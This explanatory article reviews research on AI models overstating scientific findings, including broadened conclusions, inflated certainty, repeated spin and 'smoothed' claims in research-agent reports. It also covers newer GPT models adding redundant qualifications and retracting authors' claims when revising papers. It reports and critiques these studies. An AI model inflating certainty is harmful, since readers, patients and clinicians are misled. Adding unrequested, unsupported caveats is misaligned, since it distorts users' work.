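The *Journal Watch* writers also don't represent people in general, because they are specialists writing for other clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to hype a finding and may overgeneralize more often. Grawitch, who also objected to using abstracts as a standard, considers *Journal Watch* another deliberately narrow standard. He thinks some of the gap may reflect a difference in genre, since the experts were writing for doctors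 and the chatbots had no instructions about their audience.

That is a fair objection to any claim that chatbots are worse than humans. It is less persuasive as a defense of the chatbot summaries, because the experts' summaries were about as general as the articles and clinicians still found them useful enough to read. Short medical summaries therefore don't have to broaden a study's conclusions.

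### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more, and the press covered this prominently. The claim is hard to check because the older models' main results cover all 200 abstracts, while the newer models' results cover only the medical ones.

Mixing the two sets makes the increase look too steep. On all 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 20.5% of conclusions, while on the medical abstracts ChatGPT-4o broadened 48%. But more than half of the 200 abstracts were already generalized, so GPT-4 Turbo had fewer chances to go wrong. The odds ratios of 2.6 and 9 suffer from much the same problem. A fair comparison uses the medical abstracts for both and the same plain request:

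| Developer | Older model (net count) | Newer models (net count) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (14), GPT-4 Turbo (30) | ChatGPT-4o (45), ChatGPT-4.5 (21) |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 (31) | LLaMA 3.3 (69) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (−1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (20) |

The increase survives, though it is smaller for OpenAI than the odds ratios suggest. With 100 abstracts, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the two sets of summaries were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from GPT-4 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. For LLaMA it would be about 26 to 50 points, and for Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 about 9 to 33. (The models summarized the same abstracts, so the true margins are probably narrower.)

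LLaMA provides the clearest evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee used both versions through an API at a temperature of 0.7, and both have 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so neither the settings nor the size of the model can explain why the net count more than doubled. The training data or the training method must have changed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are harder to compare over time because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 were tested through an API, and their successors through chat websites, where the company chooses the temperature and may add instructions that users can't see. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference overall between models used through the websites and models set to a temperature of 0.7, but the website could still explain part of the rise from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7.

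The trend also has two exceptions. ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a research preview, had a lower net count than GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek's count of 26 with the plain request was also lower than those of the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. Utrecht University nevertheless named DeepSeek as a newer model that did worse, and it did do worse than GPT-4 Turbo with the other two prompts and on the full articles.

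All of this evidence dates from March 2025 or earlier. Three developers each released at least one later model that broadened conclusions more often than one of their earlier models. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training is the cause, but they could not test this in their study.

### Does Claude differ from the originals?

According to Peters and Chin-Yee, summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. The four exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three versions of Claude. Partly for this reason, they recommend Claude for summarizing research.

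Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a doubtful exception. Its results are almost the same as those of ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper places among the six:

| | ChatGPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized summaries (of 100) | 41 | 40 |
| Regression estimate | 0.883 | 0.824 |
| Odds ratio | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| p-value | .047 | .064 |

The two p-values fall on either side of the usual threshold of .05. But in their methods section, Peters and Chin-Yee set a stricter threshold of .025 for this analysis, again to allow for multiple tests, and neither model meets it. By that standard, five of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts, though the preprint and the published version both give six.

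The 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7's odds ratio runs from just under 1 to more than 5. The data are compatible with both no difference and a large one, so the lack of statistical significance isn't evidence that there is no difference.

Claude 3.7 broadened the conclusions of 22 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 2. McNemar's test uses only the cases that changed category to compare how often the summaries and the abstracts were generalized, and it gives a p-value far below .001 for these counts. This simpler test gives a clearer result than the regression, probably because the regression must also separate the effect of the model from the effect of the website's temperature, which is hard to do because Peters and Chin-Yee tested Claude 3.7 only on the website.

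Claude 3.7 broadened more conclusions than it narrowed partly because 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions that it could broaden, and only 20 had generalized conclusions that it could narrow. A model that made careless changes in both directions would also broaden more conclusions than it narrowed. Claude 3.7 broadened 28% of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 10% of the generalized ones, which suggests a tendency to broaden claims, although that 10% is only two abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were nearly equal, at 18% and 15%, so its changes look more like inconsistency than a tendency in one direction.

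The recommendation to use Claude still has some support. With the plain request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest net count of the six newer models, and Claude 3.7 had the second lowest, though by a single summary. But the data don't show that Claude models consistently avoided overgeneralizing. On the same 100 abstracts, the number of generalized summaries rose from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7. Live Science reported that Claude did well on every criterion in the study, but Peters and Chin-Yee never tested Claude on full articles or compared it with the medical experts.

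### Later models

Peters and Chin-Yee offered their method as a benchmark that anyone could apply to new models. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication, a formal comment on the statistics or a test of 2026 models using the same coding. Developers have since replaced all ten models in the study, so its percentages describe chatbots that most people no longer use.

The closest thing to a follow-up is an informal check by Grawitch, who used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear", and he suggests that the problem may depend partly on the model version. He rightly calls the test anecdotal. Even ChatGPT-4o summarized 40% of the restricted medical abstracts without broadening their conclusions, so finding no broadening in a summary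 of one article would not have been surprising in 2025 either.

The choice of article weakens the check further. Peters and Chin-Yee write in their abstract that their results "indicate a strong bias in many widely used LLMs". That conclusion is in the present tense, so the abstract would probably count as generalized under their coding. In that case, no summary of it could count as an overgeneralization.

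## How models change the certainty of a finding

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not count. They had five language models reword sentences from research papers and radiology reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. For example, one paper suggested that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time, and Gemini changed this to "is strongest" in its paraphrase.

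### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose every text x expresses some degree of certainty c(x), from 0 to 1. If x_o is the original and x_M is the model's version, the change in certainty is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive δ means certainty inflation, and a negative δ means that the model's version is more tentative. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of text pairs in a dataset D that show any change at all:

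$$\mathrm{CD}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_o, x_M) \sim D}\left[\mathbb{1}_{[\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0]}\right]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 if the certainty changed and 0 if it didn't, and E denotes the average over all pairs. If 30 of 100 paraphrases are firmer than the originals and 18 are more tentative, CD is 48%. Unlike Peters and Chin-Yee's net count, CD adds the changes in both directions.

Belem and colleagues used a model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, instead of calculating c(x). The judge compared the two texts without being told which was the original and rated the pair on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. Its ratings matched the average view of a group of human raters better than a typical individual rater's did.

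CD covers certainty only, so a paraphrase that widened a claim but kept its hedge shouldn't add to it.

### Five models and four tasks

Belem and colleagues took their scientific sentences from SPICED, a dataset that pairs findings from research papers with news reports of the same findings. They used 397 pairs in which the finding was a single sentence, and gave the models only the finding. They took 800 medical sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. They chose half of these sentences because the sentences expressed uncertainty, so hedges are more common in this sample than in ordinary reports.

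Each model paraphrased both the scientific findings and the radiology sentences. It also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and the radiology sentences in simpler language for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty differed from the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average |
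|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Every model changed the certainty of scientific findings more often when it wrote in a news style. In that style, Claude and Gemini often began sentences with stock phrases from science journalism. According to one original sentence, some studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered" and Gemini's began "Researchers have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence".

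These percentages include very small changes. Counting only the pairs that the judge rated as clearly different lowers the range for news style from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Most of the shifts were therefore slight, such as "show" becoming "demonstrate", and a reader might not notice them. For four of the five models, clear rises in certainty were still 1.4 to 1.8 times as common as clear falls.

### Rises and falls

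Belem and colleagues report that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The ratio of rises to falls varied by model and type of text:

| Model | Science | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Llama had the highest rate of distortion, but it made scientific findings more certain about as often as it made them less certain. With radiology sentences, it reduced certainty more often than it increased it. A high distortion rate can therefore reflect careless rewording without a tendency to increase certainty.

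The task affects certainty at least as much as the choice of model does. Across the five models, 26.7% of the plain scientific paraphrases were firmer than the originals and 23.9% were more tentative, a nearly even split. (Belem and colleagues give a ratio of firmer to more tentative paraphrases of 1.4, probably because they averaged the five models' separate ratios.) In news style, 39.7% were firmer and 24.6% were more tentative. Asking for a news style thus raised the share of firmer versions by 13 percentage points but barely changed the share of more tentative ones, so a user who asks for a lively write-up of a finding runs a greater risk of inflated certainty than one who asks for a paraphrase.

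Models also have little room to make a heavily hedged sentence more tentative or a flat assertion firmer. To allow for this, the researchers ranked the original findings by certainty and compared equal-sized groups from the top and bottom. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also made about 20% of the most certain findings firmer. In one case, the claim that a single meal had a lasting effect was introduced with "We show that" in the original and "Our analysis proves that" in the model's version.

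### Do shorter sentences explain the result?

Hedges take up words, so a model may drop "the evidence suggests that" just to shorten a sentence. Belem and colleagues tested this with a regression that accounted for changes in length, changes in meaning, and differences between models. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, but news style still raised the chance of inflated certainty after these adjustments.

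The researchers then looked only at outputs whose length was within one word of the original's. For several models, about 45–55% of these outputs in news style still expressed more certainty than the originals. Cutting words therefore accounts for some of the added certainty but not all of it. A model can also add certainty without shortening the text, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

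### Larger models

The five models in the main experiment were mostly small, cheap ones. For the news task, the researchers also tested larger models from three developers:

| Model | Any change (%) | Firmer (%) | More tentative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| gpt-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
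| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The larger Claude models inflated certainty less often, although even Opus 4.7 did so in nearly a third of its outputs. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its smallest version did, but it made findings more tentative twice as often as it made them firmer. The judge was a GPT-5.4 model and might have been biased toward models from its own family. But an older classifier unrelated to GPT also showed gpt-5.4-mini lowering certainty more often than raising it in this task.

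GPT-5.4 did the opposite with radiology paraphrases, making 16.2% of them more certain than the original and only 2.8% more tentative. No model in the study can be considered safe based on its results on one task.

### Repeated paraphrasing

People often pass a text through a chatbot more than once, or ask it to shorten a summary it has already written. To see whether the changes build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original sentence.

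For scientific findings, nearly all of the rises and falls in certainty came in the first round. For radiology sentences, the rises continued in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of these sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share that had become more tentative hardly changed. If each round had inflated 20% of the sentences not yet inflated, the total after five rounds would have been 67%, so some sentences were more likely to be inflated than others. This makes sense because half the sample had been chosen for its uncertainty, and many of the other sentences had no hedge to lose.

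The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges as the scientific ones (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54), so the models had more hedges to weaken or remove. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". A model that receives only the latest version has no evidence that the radiologist had doubts. This would help explain why radiology sentences that had become firmer than the original rarely switched back, while those that had become more tentative did so more often.

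Scientific findings and X-ray reports differ in many ways besides their hedges, so the hedges alone may not explain the results. A scientific finding is usually a general claim that a model may have seen in training, whereas a radiology sentence describes one patient. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on familiar, more confident wordings for general claims, which could explain why the first round changed so many of them. They found no meaningful link between a model's apparent belief in a finding and whether it inflated that finding's certainty.

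### From sentences to abstracts

The main results come from models paraphrasing single sentences, not summarizing whole papers. The researchers chose single sentences so that changes in content would not confound the comparison. But unlike a paraphrase, a summary leaves out most of the paper, and the omitted text can include the sentence that expresses doubt.

A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The same five models paraphrased 500 research abstracts from 2020 and summarized each one in a single sentence. A model judge matched the findings in each output with those in the abstract and compared their certainty. The share of matched claims in which it found a change ranged from 15.0% for gpt-5.4-nano to 24.8% for Gemini. Increases in certainty were more common than decreases, by a factor of 3.1 for gpt-5.4-nano and up to 11.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the models reworded whole findings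 sections from radiology reports, the judge found changes in only 2–5% of sentences.

The lean towards certainty was thus much stronger in abstracts than in single sentences, but the researchers did not check this version of the judge against human raters, and they describe the results as initial evidence. The percentages also can't be compared directly with those for sentences, because an abstract usually makes several claims and any of them can change. If each output contained four claims, and each claim had an independent 20% chance of changing, 59% of outputs would have at least one change. The judge also scored only claims that appeared in both texts, so a summary that left out a caveat would not count as distorted.

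### Hedges in published abstracts

If researchers use models to draft and edit their papers, the same changes could show up in the scientific literature. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, divided at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the abstracts, ten hedges, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

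This drop is small in absolute terms, from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four, with abstracts averaging 177 words in both periods. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared separately at the two conferences with papers from both periods (31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR).

The evidence that language models caused the drop is only correlational. Jang and colleagues did not know which authors had used a model, and a comparison of two periods can't show whether hedging was already declining before 2022. Over the same years, the field's topics shifted and the average paper grew from about 9,400 to 13,900 words, which gave authors more room to put their caveats outside the abstract. The mix of authors may also matter, since writers in different languages and fields hedge at different rates, according to research reviewed in *Will AI be overconfident about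 academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026).

Jang and colleagues argue that the loss of hedges without an increase in assertive language points to language models, because a change in the field's norms would have caused both. This argument is weak because reviewers or writing guides could easily have led authors to avoid "may" and "possibly" without making them write "prove" more often.

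Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, examined 149,452 civil engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025 and found that hedging dropped markedly from about 2024. They used words that had suddenly become popular, such as "enhance" and "underscore", to identify abstracts that a model had probably influenced. The drop was concentrated in these abstracts, with a smaller one in the rest.

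The timing and the concentration make language models a more plausible cause than the conference data alone do. But nobody knows which abstracts a model helped to write, and the method may itself produce part of the result. One of the marker words is "demonstrate", and an author who writes that the results "demonstrate" something has less need for "suggest". Abstracts selected partly because they contain "demonstrate" might therefore have fewer hedges whoever wrote them. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), which tracks other features of style in more than 600,000 preprint abstracts, lists other possible causes of recent changes, including translation tools and new editing practices.

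### Models that add doubts

Some recent models add qualifications to research papers when they revise them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT, so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted the qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs that analyzed results, the original text had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's.

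Astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9% of them. One paper had used readability scores to confirm that one type of summary simplified its source more, but in response to a similar prompt, Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Although that change was unnecessary, two PhD students who checked a set of Astra's changes against the full papers judged most of its retractions warranted. But of the 60 added qualifications they checked, from three models, both students called 36 redundant and 16 warranted.

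Whether models add unsupported qualifications depends heavily on what the user asks for. None of the 12 models added them when asked only to polish the paragraph, and the three models tested over three rounds of polishing still added none. All three models that were asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, did add them. But Liao and colleagues' main measures count added doubts and weakened claims, not lost hedges, so a polished paragraph could score zero for added doubts even if the model had removed a "may".

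These results are consistent with the decline in abstracts, because the conference papers date from 2025 or earlier, before GPT-5.5 came out, and Liao and colleagues studied body paragraphs. If many authors now ask the newest GPT models to prepare their papers for review, hedging in published papers could rise again.

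## Conclusions drawn from abstracts or from many papers

A chatbot can also overstate a finding because its source text already overstates it. Many journal articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to a paper's abstract.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall tested whether authors sound surer of a result in the abstract than elsewhere in the paper. He took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals and gave the full text of each to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model. The model named the article's main result, then rated how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Naming the result first made it more likely that the three ratings were about the same claim.

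The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, which covered agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability. The abstract had the highest rating in the healthcare and chemistry journals, and the conclusion had the highest in some others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings. Authors in these two fields made the weakest claims overall, and those in the formal sciences made the strongest.

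These results cast some doubt on Grawitch's view that authors are more cautious in the abstract than in the discussion. But he and Thelwall could both be right, since an author can hedge the main result in the discussion and still speculate there about its wider implications.

Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how a model reads each section. But GPT-OSS rated all three sections in one answer with the whole paper in front of it, so its ratings may partly reflect patterns it learned about abstracts and discussions in general. He also had to drop articles that lacked any of the sections, which left only 193 of the 1,217 humanities articles. The main limitation is that the model wrote no summaries, so the study shows how reading only abstracts could make a model overconfident, but not that this happens. Access to the full text wouldn't be enough to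 prevent overstatement, since the chatbots that Peters and Chin-Yee tested on full articles also broadened conclusions.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Authors sometimes describe a treatment more favorably than their results justify, which researchers call spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin in an abstract affects how models interpret a trial. They cite a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

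They used 30 pairs of abstracts that a team led by Boutron had prepared for a 2014 study of human experts. All 30 original abstracts contained spin and described cancer trials that found no significant difference on any primary outcome (the main result a trial sets out to measure). Boutron's team had rewritten each one without the spin, at about the same length, and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

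One of the trials compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 patients. The disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with treatment B, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (P = .43). The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that it offered patients an additional option, while the rewritten abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

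Yun and colleagues had 22 models rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. The gap was 0.71 points for the experts in the 2014 study, and every model had a larger gap, even those that were good at recognizing spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for all the models.

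Part of the gap is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract sometimes report different numbers. One trial tested whether an additional procedure helped doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. The original abstract reported higher detection among women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% against 11.4%). The rewritten one reported the comparison for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%), where the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after the original abstract and 3 after the rewritten one. A model given only the original can't take the comparison for all the women into account. But the experts worked from the same abstracts, and their ratings changed much less.

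To test whether the models passed the spin on, Yun and colleagues had each one summarize the abstracts for a fifth-grade reader. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The gaps were 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, close to those from the abstracts. So the summaries still contained spin, although the researchers say it is unclear whether the models made it worse. No lay readers rated the summaries, and models that are easily swayed by spin may respond to it more strongly than a patient would.

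The effect was smaller in a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average gap was 1.99 points for the abstracts and between 0.80 and 1.70 for the summaries. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin in this set, and may have removed less spin than Boutron's team did.

A summary that repeats an abstract's spin is faithful to the abstract but not warranted by the trial's results, so a checker would need those results to catch the error.

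### Combining medical studies

When several studies address the same question, a model also has to weigh each one. Most tests of this skill use systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and state what they show together. The nonprofit Cochrane publishes thousands of these reviews on health.

In an early study, *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023), Tang, Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT write four-sentence summaries of the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews, with the conclusions removed. The reviewers had already combined the studies, so the models only had to summarize one document at a time. The researchers called it a "certainty illusion" when a summary was more or less certain than the review. Some summaries also overgeneralized the conclusion by leaving out a key detail, such as the type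 of dementia. ChatGPT made more errors when it read the whole abstract except the conclusions than when it read only the objectives and main results.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews, giving them the underlying studies as full texts or abstracts. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same when one treatment was compared with another. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there wasn't enough data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. The models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, and tended to choose a more definite answer.

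DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely too readily on individual studies. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study pointed to, which weakens the evidence. If the model misread a study on its own, it probably also misread it as part of a group.

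Research agents have a harder task because they must find the studies before combining them. They search the web, read some of what they find and write a report with citations. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave models and agents 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews and tried to block access to the reviews. They broke each conclusion into single facts and had a model compare these with the review. Their main score combines the share of an agent's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covers. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.337 for the best of the eight systems in the main test and 0.411 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model.

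These scores don't measure overstatement separately, because an agent also loses points for leaving something out or getting the direction of an effect wrong. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs more closely. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" or inventing the size of an effect. Only 6 had problems with finding or choosing sources. Some conclusions were also too broad, but 20 logs are too few to estimate reliably how common each error is.

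### How researchers define and score smoothing

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured overstatement in agents' reports directly. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than all the evidence together warrants.

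The second condition separates smoothing from pure invention. It also explains why an ordinary citation check can miss smoothing, since a real source may support the claim while others in the same report limit or contradict it.

One question in the study was which of two ways of building models that handle both text and images was more promising. The first converts images into tokens, which the model predicts one at a time, as it does words. The second, used in the image generator Stable Diffusion, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, concluded that for a single general-purpose model the token approach "appears more promising".

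To score the report, a model first extracts its main conclusions, usually four to eight. The model must keep the original wording, including any hedges or limits in nearby sentences, so that the agent gets credit for qualifying its claims. In this case, the model kept "appears" and the restriction to general-purpose models.

Next, the model searches the full text of every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports the claim and once for evidence a skeptic would raise against it. In the first search, the model found that people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. In the second, it found that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test of image generators. Both results came from the paper that introduced Emu3.

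The model then sorts the evidence by which aspect of the claim it addresses. One aspect here was the two approaches' performance and computing needs, and another was how well each fits the way developers train language models. Both Emu3 results belong to the first aspect, so the judge receives them together. A simple count of sources for and against the claim would not show which aspect each result addresses.

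Finally, GPT-5 reads the claim and the sorted evidence and decides on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | add a caveat |
| 3 | change the claim's scope, certainty or comparison |
| 4 | narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | replace the conclusion |

Luna's claim got a 4. The evidence showed that the token approach worked and was improving quickly, but several studies had found that diffusion models, or hybrids of the two approaches, improved more with scale and used less computing power. The claim included the word "appears", but the sources did not support the ranking even tentatively.

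A claim can get a good score despite a lot of contrary evidence. Another report predicted that reinforcement learning, especially with rewards that a program can check, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The two searches found 61 pieces of evidence for this claim and 77 against it, but it got a 2. Much of the contrary evidence showed that other methods also work, which doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from being mainstream.

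### Results for seven research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. Four were general models with web search, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The seven systems produced nearly 5,700 claims in total. The researchers call claims that score 3 or more materially smoothed, and those that score 4 or 5 severely smoothed. The table gives the percentage of materially smoothed claims for each dataset, with the range for severe smoothing in the last column.

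| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 32 | 23 | 23 | 2–4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 45 | 52 | 54 | 3–8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 46 | 54 | 58 | 5–9 |
| QUEST | 55 | 64 | 68 | 73 | 12–23 |
| DR Tulu | 61 | 68 | 59 | 62 | 7–13 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 22–35 |

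Every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its scored claims on every dataset. A typical ResearcherBench report had six or seven scored claims, so about two would be materially smoothed in a report by Sol, three or four in one by Opus 5.5, and six in one by Gemini. For every system except Gemini, severe smoothing was much less common, and most flagged claims were defensible with the missing qualification added.

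The exact percentages depend on the judge, GPT-5, whose score matched a human rater's only a little over half the time. GPT-5 also comes from the same developer as Sol and Luna, which is a reason for some caution about their lead over the Claude models. Gemini's results are so much worse than the rest that a moderate bias in the judge probably doesn't explain them.

The researchers saw three patterns in the smoothed claims. In one, an agent turned a result from a particular setting into a general rule. For example, one report included the claim that a family of image models needed "substantially fewer parameters" than the alternatives, although many models in that family have as many or more. In another, the wording was too definitive. One report described a training method that "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but according to the report's sources, the method only reduces it. Both errors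 also occur in summaries of a single paper.

The third pattern can arise only when an agent combines findings. One report recommended three techniques for making a large model respond faster and said that together they would keep delays under control. Each technique had worked in some setting, but none of the sources had tested all three at once, and each can add delays of its own. A fact-checker who checked the techniques separately would find support for each.

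### What predicted smoothing

An agent that reads more sources has more disagreement to compress into each conclusion, so it might smooth over more of it. Singha Roy and colleagues compared averages for the different systems and found that those citing more documents tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match), as did those writing longer claims (0.43). Gemini cited the most documents, with 31 to 49 per report.

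Within a single system, both relationships almost disappeared (0.03 and 0.02). Gemini's reports with 50 citations were not clearly worse than its reports with 20, which is evidence against the idea that citing more documents causes smoothing. QUEST's results are also evidence against it, since QUEST cited only about ten documents per report and still smoothed more than half its claims. The correlation across systems probably reflects other differences in how their developers built them. Within systems, longer reports had slightly more smoothing (0.12), but the number of claims made no difference overall.

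Smoothing seemed more pronounced when the user asked which of two approaches was better, perhaps because the question implies that there is a winner, and an agent may drop qualifications to justify its choice. It also seemed more pronounced in overviews of a topic, where an agent may generalize from one result to the whole field. These observations come from reading the reports, and the researchers did not test them by rewording the same question.

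They also checked how often each agent opened the pages it cited. The figures for ResearcherBench are:

| System | Cited pages opened (%) | Materially smoothed claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 74 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 51 |
| DR Tulu | 0.5 | 61 |

Gemini is missing from the table because Google's interface doesn't show which pages it visits. Apart from QUEST, agents that opened more of their sources tended to smooth less. QUEST opened the most pages but still smoothed about twice as many claims as Sol. When it visited a page, however, a second model read the text and returned only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for, which could easily leave out the evidence against a conclusion.

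The figures for the Claude models are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models had read from search results without opening a page. They could see Luna's search results, which were excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words, so Luna wrote many of its conclusions after reading less than a paper's abstract. Because the judge compares claims with the full documents, an agent could report such an excerpt accurately and still get a 3 for missing a limitation further down the page. Giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited reduced smoothing, but only modestly without further instructions.

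## How well the measurements work

Peters and Chin-Yee had people code the grammar of each text. Belem and colleagues had a model compare the certainty of two texts, and Singha Roy and colleagues had a model score claims against the evidence behind them. These methods measure different things, so they can give opposite results for the same sentence. They also rank the models differently. Claude models overgeneralized least in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study but did not come first in either of the 2026 studies.

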